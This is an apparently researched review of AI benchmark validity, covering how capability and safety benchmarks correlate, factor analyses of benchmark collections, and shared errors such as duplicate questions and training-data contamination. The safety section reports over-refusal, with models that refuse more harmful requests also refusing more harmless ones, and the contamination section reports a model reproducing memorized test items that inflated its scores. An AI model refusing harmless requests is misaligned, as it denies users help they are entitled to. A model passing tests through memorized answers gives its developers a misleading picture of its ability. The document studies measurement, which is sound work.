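The researchers could not build a complete matrix because nobody has written tests of every concept in every format. Instead, they read what each benchmark's designers said it measured and gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. For example, they labeled one dataset for "content safety" and another for "safety discrimination capabilities" as "safety detection". Rankings should then correlate strongly within a label and less strongly between labels.

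The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of them, the best model scored too close to the median model for the ranking to mean much. The other four agreed poorly with the results of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study that shared 14 benchmarks and three models with this one. The average rank correlation (ρ) with HELM's results was 0.74 on the ten shared benchmarks the researchers kept and 0.25 on the four they dropped.

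Part of that difference is automatic, since the researchers dropped the four benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's. The rankings also cover only three models, so two unrelated rankings would match exactly one time in six. But the models' answers show that something was wrong with the dropped benchmarks. The prompt for one of them, bAbI, asked for a single word, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two, such as "west north" for a route. A model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

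Models from the same family tend to have similar scores, so the 53 models provide less evidence than 53 unrelated ones would. Desai and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole families at random and recalculating the correlations each time.

They also compared benchmarks question by question, using the 37 that mark each answer right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model twice, once with one ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They fitted both versions to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If two benchmarks measure different things, giving each AI model two abilities should raise the AUC.

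| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from two abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Reasoning and knowledge

Except for summarization, capability benchmarks correlated as strongly across labels as within them. With summarization excluded, the difference between the average correlation within labels and the average between labels rounded to 0.00.

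The question-level results agree, since assuming two abilities instead of one improved the predictions less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. The reasoning label is very broad, covering school mathematics, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, and filling in missing entries in a table. The test conditions may have made the label even less distinct, because models could use at most five tokens on a multiple-choice question, too few to write out a chain of reasoning.

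This is evidence against a separate reasoning ability, at least one that these benchmarks measure. It is weaker than it looks because, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge, they did not first remove the effect of general ability. Suppose knowledge benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 on a general factor and reasoning benchmarks have loadings of 0.6. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark will correlate at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while two reasoning benchmarks will correlate at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from the general factor. If a real reasoning ability adds 0.15, the total is 0.51, still less than 0.54, so comparing the raw correlations would hide that ability.

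Subtracting the general part would leave 0.15 between the two reasoning benchmarks and nothing between reasoning and knowledge. Desai and colleagues suggest this kind of correction for future work. The correction matters especially here because the models differ so much in size. Zhang and colleagues also found hints of a hidden narrower ability, in mathematics, in their equal-training experiment.

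### Safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks that shared a label often disagreed. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities, and many pairs labelled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero.

When two tests of one trait fail to agree, Campbell and Fiske consider three possible explanations: neither test measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. Desai and colleagues take the third possibility seriously and compare such concepts to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs. The signs need not correlate for doctors to use the total. Bias could be similar, since a model might treat job applicants fairly but still repeat stereotypes in stories.

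If so, low correlations show that one bias benchmark can't substitute for another, and that a developer who reports a single bias score has left most of the concept untested. They don't show that any of the benchmarks is bad.

Some safety benchmarks partly track general capability. Ren and colleagues found that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. Desai and colleagues, who cite that study, found in their own data that benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference was 0.04, ignoring whether the correlations were positive or negative.

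On privacy and unsafe behaviour, more capable models tended to get worse safety scores. That is unsurprising for WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because more capable models generally know more. But because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, a model that knows the answers and withholds them can get the same score as one that doesn't know them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions.

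Refusal is the clearest case of a safety concept that differs from capability. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores mean better behaviour on both, but model rankings on the two had an average correlation of −0.42. Models that turned down more harmful requests also tended to turn down more harmless ones. The same language model graded several benchmarks of both kinds, so a shared format alone can't explain the negative correlation.

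It is less clear whether this means there are two abilities. A single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. A model that refused everything would get full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal. The large AUC gain of 0.062 doesn't settle whether there are two abilities, because the shared-ability model can't represent a tendency that helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other. Developers want a model that can tell the two kinds of request apart, and measuring that requires both scores together.

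### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues tested the influence of design in two ways. They first took bias benchmarks that give separate scores for race and gender. If gender bias is a distinct trait, one benchmark's gender score should correlate more with another benchmark's gender score than with its own race score. Instead, the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks.

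Collection 2 shows this pattern, but "method" here includes the wording, the scoring rule and the designers' idea of what bias is, all of which two scores from one benchmark share. The result shows that the choice of benchmark matters far more than the choice of group, but it doesn't show which part of the benchmark is responsible.

The second test used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. A regression over all pairs estimated how much higher the correlation was for pairs that shared a label and for pairs that shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers scored by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When the researchers used only two formats, based on whether a language model scored the answers, the coefficient rose to 0.526 for format and fell to −0.058 for label, so a shared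 label no longer predicted a higher correlation.

The choice of benchmarks weakens the evidence from the second pair of numbers. In this group, every benchmark that uses a language model as judge tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark doesn't use one. Dividing the benchmarks by scoring method therefore gives almost the same two groups as dividing them into refusal versus reasoning and comprehension. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of format and concept when they overlap this much, so the large coefficient for format could partly reflect a real difference between refusing requests and solving problems.

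The exception is a multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark called SG-Bench. Its ranking of models grouped with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and it correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning tests, which supports a format effect. But the question-level analysis favoured separate abilities for SG-Bench and each reasoning test, with gains of 0.030 and 0.035. The three-format comparison is stronger evidence than one benchmark with mixed results, and it suggests that both label and format matter, format more so.

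Replacing one judge model with another on four benchmarks changed the main results by at most 0.06, so a quirk of one judge probably doesn't explain them, though a bias shared by both judges could. Eight of the nine main findings also held separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. However, every task was a single exchange with an automatically scored answer, so the results don't cover systems that work through a long task with tools.

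### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a set of questions about short social situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it relies on a stereotype or because it reads carelessly.

To test which explanation fits the rankings better, Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring sign, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23, so BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning test. This matters in practice because BBQ was the only bias benchmark from their collection that they found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could improve the score by making a model better at reading,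 without changing how it treats people when the text leaves room for a stereotype.

The same calculation, comparing knowledge with bias, gave 0.14 for part of the DecodingTrust benchmark. This part gives models details such as a person's race, gender, age and education, asks them to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000, and penalizes differences in the predictions between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may produce larger differences and score worse.

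The check doesn't reclassify every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark. For OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, the results ranged from −0.62 to −0.52, meaning it correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. But the comparison for BBQ depends on the other bias benchmarks, which agree poorly with each other, and that could be part of the reason BBQ looks unlike them.

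### What benchmark designers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 53.4% gave some evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. This count is generous because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of benchmarks for similar abilities, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

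The review recorded comparisons with similar benchmarks but not with dissimilar ones, so it can't show how many designers checked for discriminant validity. A designer who followed the usual practice would calculate something like the top row of the invented table and leave out the other two rows. For a new reasoning benchmark, that means reporting a high correlation with an established reasoning benchmark without checking whether the new benchmark correlates just as highly with a vocabulary test.

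Two benchmarks can disagree because their designers meant different things by the same word. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the papers they reviewed defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

### Agreement without discrimination

If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlate as highly with each other as they do among themselves, and both rank models in nearly the same order, someone choosing among widely different models may need only one of the two kinds. But there would be no justification for calling a combined score "reasoning" instead of "knowledge".

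Campbell and Fiske observed that researchers can distinguish a trait only from the others in the matrix. Social poise is easy to tell apart from an interest in art, they wrote, but a tester should also compare it with leadership. Similarly, showing that a reasoning benchmark differs from a refusal benchmark is little evidence that it differs from a test of following instructions.

A better experiment would test each concept in every format. Researchers could write multiple-choice and free-answer versions of the same reasoning problems and the same harmful requests, have people score a sample of the free answers, and test models of similar size on every version. If the two reasoning versions still agreed better than the two multiple-choice tests, format would no longer be a good explanation for the agreement. Desai and colleagues released their results for every model and question, so other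 researchers could add the missing versions without starting again.

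## Does the same underlying structure appear in unrelated benchmark collections?

Researchers have used factor analysis to count the abilities behind a whole collection of benchmarks, which correlations between pairs of benchmarks don't show. Six studies since 2023 have found anywhere from one to eight. If the count describes the AI systems, it should be the same on a different collection of benchmarks, but so far it depends heavily on how researchers count.

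### From a correlation table to factors

Suppose a group of AI systems takes six benchmarks, three on coding and three on law. Any two benchmarks on the same subject correlate at 0.7, and any two on different subjects correlate at 0.4.

The first step is to find the weighted sum of the six scores that varies most from system to system. Each standardized score has a variance of 1, and the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Here equal weights do best, and the sum has a variance of

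1 + 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.6

Statisticians call this number an eigenvalue. The six scores have a total variance of 6, so the first sum captures 60% of it. The coding total minus the law total varies most among the sums uncorrelated with the first. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 0.7 − 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, or 20% of the total. The remaining four sums have eigenvalues of 0.3 each.

These sums are called principal components, and they include whatever is peculiar to a single benchmark, such as noise. Factor analysis sets that part aside. In this example two factors reproduce all 15 correlations, and they can do so in more than one way:

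| | Description 1 | Description 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First factor | Loading of 0.74 on all six | Loading of 0.84 on coding only |
| Second factor | 0.39 on coding, −0.39 on law | Loading of 0.84 on law only |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0.57 |
| First factor's share of the common variance | 79% | 50% |

A paper that reports one dominant factor and a paper that reports two equal ones may have found the same correlations between benchmarks. In that case, they give different descriptions of the common variance, which is the part that the benchmarks share. Simple arithmetic, known as rotation, converts one description into the other, and both fit the data equally well.

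### How many factors to keep

Real correlations are less tidy, and adding factors always improves the fit a little, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Kaiser's rule, which keeps two factors in the example, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because a factor with a lower eigenvalue accounts for less variance than a single benchmark has.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of random data. A computer repeatedly generates random scores for the same number of systems and benchmarks, and researchers keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than 95% of the random ones in the same position. With 60 systems, random scores on six benchmarks often produce a second eigenvalue above 1.2, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor. With 1,000 systems they almost never do, so it would keep two, even though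 the correlations are identical. When parallel analysis finds one factor in a small sample, there may be others that the sample is too small to detect.

Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, keeps too many when there are many benchmarks and few systems. Maimon and colleagues combined it with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and kept eight factors from 60 models and 44 tasks. Random scores for that many models and tasks would give more than a dozen eigenvalues above 1. Some of the eight factors are also weak. The highest loading of any task on the social and ethical judgment factor is 0.38, so the factor explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task.

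Maimon and colleagues checked whether their factors were stable. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared at angles of less than 14 degrees to the originals. Removing any one task turned the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. This second test shows that no single task is responsible for the result, but because the other 43 tasks stayed the same each time, it doesn't show that other tasks would give the same factors. When they repeated the analysis with principal components, only the strongest dimension matched well.

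A small collection of benchmarks can also largely determine how many components are found. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied Kaiser's rule to 19 models and five benchmarks and kept one component, which explained 90% of the variance. The other four components had eigenvalues totaling 0.5, so none could have reached the rule's threshold of 1. The five benchmarks did not include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which had a correlation of only 0.04 with the coding benchmark HumanEval in the same paper. Including MMLU-Pro might have produced a second component.

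### Six studies and four sources of data

The earliest of the six studies is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), in which Burnell and colleagues analysed results from HELM. The two most recent use a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. They are Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*

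| Study | Source of scores | Models | Benchmarks | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | HELM | 29 | 27 tasks | Parallel analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | Open LLM Leaderboard (shared with Kearns) | 591 | 12 tests | Factors proposed in advance, then revised to fit | A general factor and a narrower one |
| Maimon and colleagues | Their own tests | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight factors |
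| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard (shared with Ilić and Gignac) | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | Parallel analysis | Five factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Artificial Analysis (shared with Zhu) | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor |
| Zhu | Artificial Analysis (shared with Haznitrama and colleagues) | 96 | 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor |

The two studies that found a single factor are not independent replications, because both use data from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same harness. Any distortion from that harness would affect both. The studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Kearns overlap less. Both used open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, but Ilić and Gignac's tests came mostly from MMLU, while Kearns used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and logic puzzles.

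Sample size probably explains part of the difference between one factor and five. With 4,395 models, chance produces hardly any correlation, so even a small shared pattern passes parallel analysis. With 96 models and 12 benchmarks, a second factor needs an eigenvalue of at least 1.57 to pass. Kearns's five factors are therefore compatible with the one-factor results, and don't show that puzzles draw on more abilities than other benchmarks do.

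Three of the studies give similar figures for the size of the largest factor, but the figures are shares of different totals. Haznitrama and colleagues' 75% is a share of all the variance. Kearns's 72% is a share of the common variance among five factors, and Zhu's 74.5% is a share of the common variance among three. Parallel analysis had kept only one factor in Zhu's data, but a single factor would have accounted for 100% of the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to calculate the largest factor's share.

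More broadly, a large shared dimension does recur, whether the tests are puzzles, school subjects or paid office work. In three of the four sources, tests mostly correlate positively, with average correlations of 0.56 on HELM, 0.64 and 0.73 in the two studies of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 0.79 in Zhu's data.

The narrower factors have not recurred in the same way. Burnell and colleagues found a reasoning factor that included two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, along with the bias benchmark BBQ. But Maimon and colleagues found that BBQ belonged with short questions about whether one sentence implies another, with a loading of 0.73, and that the mathematics benchmarks belonged to other factors. Both mathematics benchmarks had positive loadings on the precision factor, while BBQ had a loading of −0.29.

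Ilić and Gignac tried to find narrower factors that match a theory of human abilities, with separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. According to Kearns, they could not get that structure to fit acceptably. They ended up with the general factor and a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

### Adjusting for model size

Kearns attributes the dominant factor mainly to model size. To see how much of the agreement could be explained by size, he fitted a curve that predicts each puzzle score from a model's parameter count. He then subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34. Parallel analysis kept six factors instead of five.

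This drop is about as large as expected. Parameter count explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in the individual puzzle scores. If it explained 32% in a typical case, the formula used for release date in the section on the three views gives a remaining correlation of (0.64 − 0.32)/0.68, or 0.47. Three quarters of the average correlation remained after the adjustment, although a better measure of scale might have removed more.

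The disappearance of the dominant factor is a separate result, and size turns out to have had little to do with it. Kearns's preferred model differs from ordinary factor analysis in two ways. It includes parameter count, and it converts the scores to a log-odds scale with an allowance for guessing, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom. He also tried the conversion alone:

| Version of the model | Shares of the three largest factors |
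|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | First factor 72%, second 16% |
| Converted scores, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Converted scores, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The conversion alone reduced the largest share from 72% to 41%, and adding size did not change it further. The factors in this model can also correlate with each other, as in Description 2 above, so two similarly large factors don't rule out a general ability behind both. In the final version, the three largest factors all rose with parameter count. Kearns's results show that scale contributes to the correlations, but not that the general factor is only a proxy for scale.

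### Adjusting for release date

Developers of the leading commercial models mostly keep parameter counts secret, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. A coverage rule left 421 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting, and the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work. They include GDPval, where judges compare pieces of professional work, and a simulation of customer service at a bank. Zhu wanted to know whether these benchmarks measure something that academic tests miss, and wrote four hypotheses with numerical thresholds before collecting the data. The evidence that the hypotheses came first is modest, because file records date the plan only 59 minutes before the data and Zhu deposited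 it publicly afterwards.

The first eigenvalue was 9.53, and chance would seldom produce one above 1.79. The second was 0.91, so parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both keep only one factor. A third method, which weighs fit against the number of factors, selected four.

Scores on the largest factor rose with release date, and a curve based on date explained 50.5% of their variation. Zhu then removed each benchmark's straight-line trend over time, including any real progress, and repeated the analysis. Parallel analysis still kept one factor, whereas a general factor that was only a time trend would have disappeared. In the three-factor version, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

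That fall of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point threshold, so Zhu reported the hypothesis as not met. Zhu acknowledges that the threshold was based on a misreading of Kearns that attributed the whole fall from 72% to 41% to size. The uncertainty matters more than the narrow miss, because the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, and these 96 configurations therefore can't show whether date adjustment shrinks the factor.

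The largest factor's share varies with how the analysis is done. Keeping only each model's best setting removed seven of the 96 rows and raised the share before date adjustment from 74.5% to 90.2%. Adjusting for date then lowered it by 24.1 points, a larger fall than with all 96 rows. Converting scores to log-odds raised the share to 91.8%, although a similar conversion had sharply lowered it in Kearns's data. A difference of 10 or 20 points between two collections could therefore come from the choice of rows or scale. The number of factors that survive date adjustment stayed at one, and it is better evidence than the share.

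The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the planned rule. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But a general knowledge benchmark that penalizes invented answers, and does not test office work, also loaded on that factor at 0.69. Two of the three pairs of factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72, so the factors look more like variations on overall ability than separate capabilities.

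### Do more factors predict better?

If a second or third factor describes something real, it should help predict scores that weren't used to find it. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, once using a system's average score and once using its scores on three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each prediction, leaving out the systems whose scores were being predicted, so that no information could leak into the test.

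With the best-fitting method, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. The unexplained part fell by about a sixth. But the result depended on the prediction method:

| Prediction method | Reduction in squared error from using three factors |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression (linear) | 0.037 |
| Elastic net (linear) | 0.036 |
| Random forest (trees) | −0.23 |
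| Gradient boosting (trees) | −0.18 |

A linear method multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A tree method groups systems by their inputs and bases its predictions on those groups. Three factors made the tree methods' predictions worse.

The linear results deserve more weight because the tree methods were less accurate even with the average alone, and 96 systems are few examples to train them on. For ridge regression, the 95% interval on the improvement is 0.019 to 0.055. However, the plan hadn't specified a method, so this test wasn't fully pre-planned.

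The factors also improved the linear predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048) than for the economic ones, so the useful extra information isn't specific to paid work. Some of it may come from near-duplicates, since the collection includes two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Unlike a plain average, a factor can give the second version extra weight when predicting the first. Zhu did not run the harder test of hiding all the economic benchmarks at once.

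These results are compatible with the finding of a single factor. A second factor needed an eigenvalue of 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, but a much weaker pattern can still improve predictions slightly. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found similar small patterns in Hugging Face data. One general factor fitted the scores, but some pairs of benchmarks correlated more than it could explain. These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which both need a lot of knowledge, and two benchmarks of multi-step reasoning.

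Averages and factors both work best when every system has taken every benchmark, and that requirement is why Zhu's 421 configurations shrank to 96.

### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index can include systems that have no benchmark in common. The paper behind it, by Ho and colleagues (2025), puts 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale, according to Zhu. It treats a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats one question:

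log(score / (1 − score)) = steepness × (ability − difficulty)

Each system has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, which says how quickly scores rise with ability. Systems that took several benchmarks provide the links. In this invented example, both benchmarks have a steepness of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0:

| System | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark | Estimated ability |
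|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

B's score on the easy benchmark gives it an ability of 2. B scored 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3, and C's score of 73% there gives C an ability of 4. A and C never took the same test, but the model places them four points apart and predicts that C would score 98% on the easy benchmark.

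The calculation assumes that B is equally able on both benchmarks. If B's developer had trained it specially for the hard one, the calculation would underestimate that benchmark's difficulty and therefore C's ability. Such errors partly cancel when many systems link the benchmarks, but not if most developers prepare for the same ones.

It also assumes that a benchmark's difficulty relative to other benchmarks is the same for every system, which holds only if the harnesses are comparable. GPT-6 Astra's two best scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, would be more than six points apart on the scale used here. Another simplification is treating an average score as the chance of answering one question correctly. Kearns does the same and notes that this is exact only if all the questions in a test are equally hard.

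An index like this assumes that one ability is enough to explain the scores, so it can't test whether that's true. If coding and law benchmarks measured unrelated abilities, the model would still place every system on a single scale, and the only sign of trouble would be poor predictions of individual scores. Zhu's result suggests that one number predicts most of the variation among recent systems but leaves out some useful information.

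### Testing unrelated collections on the same systems

Researchers can test whether two collections share a general factor by running both on the same systems, estimating a factor from each collection separately, and correlating the two factors. This is better than correlating average scores because noise in the benchmarks lowers that correlation, and a factor model can account for the noise.

Psychologists have run this test on people. In *Just one g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues used results from 436 adults who took three collections of mental tests, each based on a different idea of what to include. The general factors from the three collections correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five collections and 500 Dutch seamen. Some correlations involving a collection of just four similar pattern puzzles were lower, with a minimum of 0.77. All the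 others were at least 0.95.

These results are strong evidence that the general factor in each broad collection wasn't a product of its designers' choices. They don't show that the factor has a single cause, because Thomson's model also predicts very high correlations if both collections draw on most of the same small skills. The pattern puzzles also show that the general factor in a narrow collection can partly reflect the test format. This is a risk for Kearns's data too, because all 19 of his tests are multiple-choice.

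None of the six studies in the table ran this test on AI systems. Haznitrama and colleagues came closest. They gave ten models adapted versions of three psychological tests: pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card game whose sorting rule changes without warning. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. That is encouraging because the tasks look so different, but with only ten models, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.97. The comparison also uses averages instead of factors and doesn't adjust for release date.

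The individual tests agreed less well. Scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average on standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of visual puzzles. The 0.87 figure comes from just six models. A narrower visual ability or a shared difficulty with reading images could produce these results.

For AI, the test would have to account for release date, which can produce a substantial correlation by itself. Zhu's largest factor has a correlation of about 0.71 with release date (R² = 0.505). If the general factors from two collections each had that correlation with date and were otherwise unrelated, they would still correlate at about 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71). Researchers would have to compare systems released within a few months of each other, or first remove the trend over time from both collections. They would also have to count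 a family of related models as fewer independent observations than the number of models in it.

The same design could test narrower abilities. A coding factor from one collection should correlate more strongly with the other collection's coding factor than with that collection's law or mathematics factors. This would avoid comparing factors by their names, which researchers choose after seeing the loadings.

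Zhu has released the scores, so anyone could start by splitting the twelve benchmarks into two groups, keeping near-duplicates such as the two Terminal-Bench versions together. A high correlation between the two groups' general factors would show that the factor doesn't depend on which group researchers use. It would not rule out an effect of the harness, because Artificial Analysis ran all twelve benchmarks. Ruling that out would require testing the same systems on collections run by separate evaluators, with different harnesses and question formats.

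## When agreement comes from shared sources of error

A shared harness is only one way that separate benchmarks can share errors. Two benchmarks may also contain the same questions, a developer may have trained its models on both, or the same language model may grade both sets of answers. Agreement is then more likely and provides weaker evidence.

### The effective number of methods

Suppose n methods measure the same quantity, and each has an error with variance v. If the errors are unrelated, the average of the n results has an error variance of v/n. If the errors of any two methods correlate at r, the variance is

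v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

A smaller number of independent methods would do equally well:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine methods with r at 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones.

| Correlation between errors (r) | 3 methods | 9 methods | 100 methods | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
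| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula doesn't account for a constant bias shared by every measurement. The correlation r measures whether errors rise and fall together from one case to the next, so it doesn't detect a mistake that adds ten points to every score. Nine benchmarks with that bias and otherwise unrelated errors would count as nine independent measurements, but their average would still be ten points too high.

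Researchers can calculate r only where they know the right answers. They can check a judge's verdicts against trusted labels, but nobody knows an AI system's true ability, so they usually estimate the r between two benchmarks from what the benchmarks are known to share.

### Does more variety always help?

The variety-of-evidence thesis is the philosophical idea that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions to it in 2002 and 2003, as Claveau and Grenier recount.

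An example shows how an exception can arise. Suppose a scoring program has a 20% chance of being sound, in which case it is always right. A broken program ignores the answers and has a 10% chance of passing any system. An AI system can do either both of two tasks or neither, and it passes once on each. The table shows how much the two passes multiply the odds that it can do both tasks.

| What a broken program does | Same program both times | Two separate programs |
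|---|---|---|
| Decides at random each time | 26 | 12 |
| Gives the same verdict every time | 3.5 | 12 |

If a broken test program gives random results, it will rarely pass the same system twice, so a second pass is evidence that the program works. In that case, running one program twice is better than running two programs once each. If a broken program always gives the same result, running it again adds no evidence, and running a separate program is much better.

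Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, showed that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are biased instead of random. But when he allowed for partial independence, he found new exceptions. Landes (2021) replied that Claveau's measure of partial independence is inconsistent and that the exceptions disappear with a better one. Claveau and Grenier found more failures and called the thesis, at best, an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

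The rule of thumb is a reasonable guide for AI evaluation because most of the errors described below recur. A model that has memorized an answer will give it again, and a judge that favors a certain style will keep favoring it.

If two tests share an error, researchers need a test without that error. New tests won't help when the systems being tested are related, because related systems amount to fewer separate cases than there are systems.

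### Questions that appear in more than one benchmark

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports about 100 pairs of identical questions between MMLU and SeaEval, about 100 between GSM8K and ToolQA, and about 80 between MATH and MMLU's mathematics questions. One shared question is how many even positive integers are smaller than 7 × 13. A lucky guess or a wrong answer key on such a question affects both scores. If two benchmarks of 500 questions share 100, the chance errors in their scores correlate at about 0.2.

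A hundred questions are less than 1% of MMLU's 14,042, so this reuse can hardly explain why large benchmarks agree. It matters more for small benchmarks and for new versions of old ones. Terminal-Bench 4 is Terminal-Bench 3 with eight tasks removed and 19 fixed, so 47 of its 66 tasks are unchanged. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) counts the two versions as one benchmark, and other researchers should do the same. For partial overlaps, researchers can delete the duplicates and recalculate the correlation.

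### Test answers in the training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test for memorized answers. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a question, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a HumanEval problem, then wrote out the next four problems in the test set, with their official solutions and a typo from the original.

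The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the answer, without having seen it in the prompt. By this rule, 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science quiz OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K had leaked to ERNIE. They then recalculated each model's average on 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
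|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE's fall from first to last doesn't show that it is the weakest of the four. Its GSM8K score drops from 91% to 17%, mostly because only a fifth of the questions can still earn credit. The published figures imply that it solved about 87% of the questions not counted as leaked, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. It may be able to do the mathematics, or it may have memorized questions that the strict rule missed. Either way, its original score is poor evidence that it was the best.

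Contamination can raise or lower agreement between benchmarks. ERNIE's leaks covered code, general knowledge, mathematics and science, so benchmarks in all four fields could agree on its high rank because of contamination. If only one benchmark leaks, its results agree less with the rest. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) simulated this by inflating some models' scores on a single benchmark, which made that benchmark's scores harder to predict from the others.

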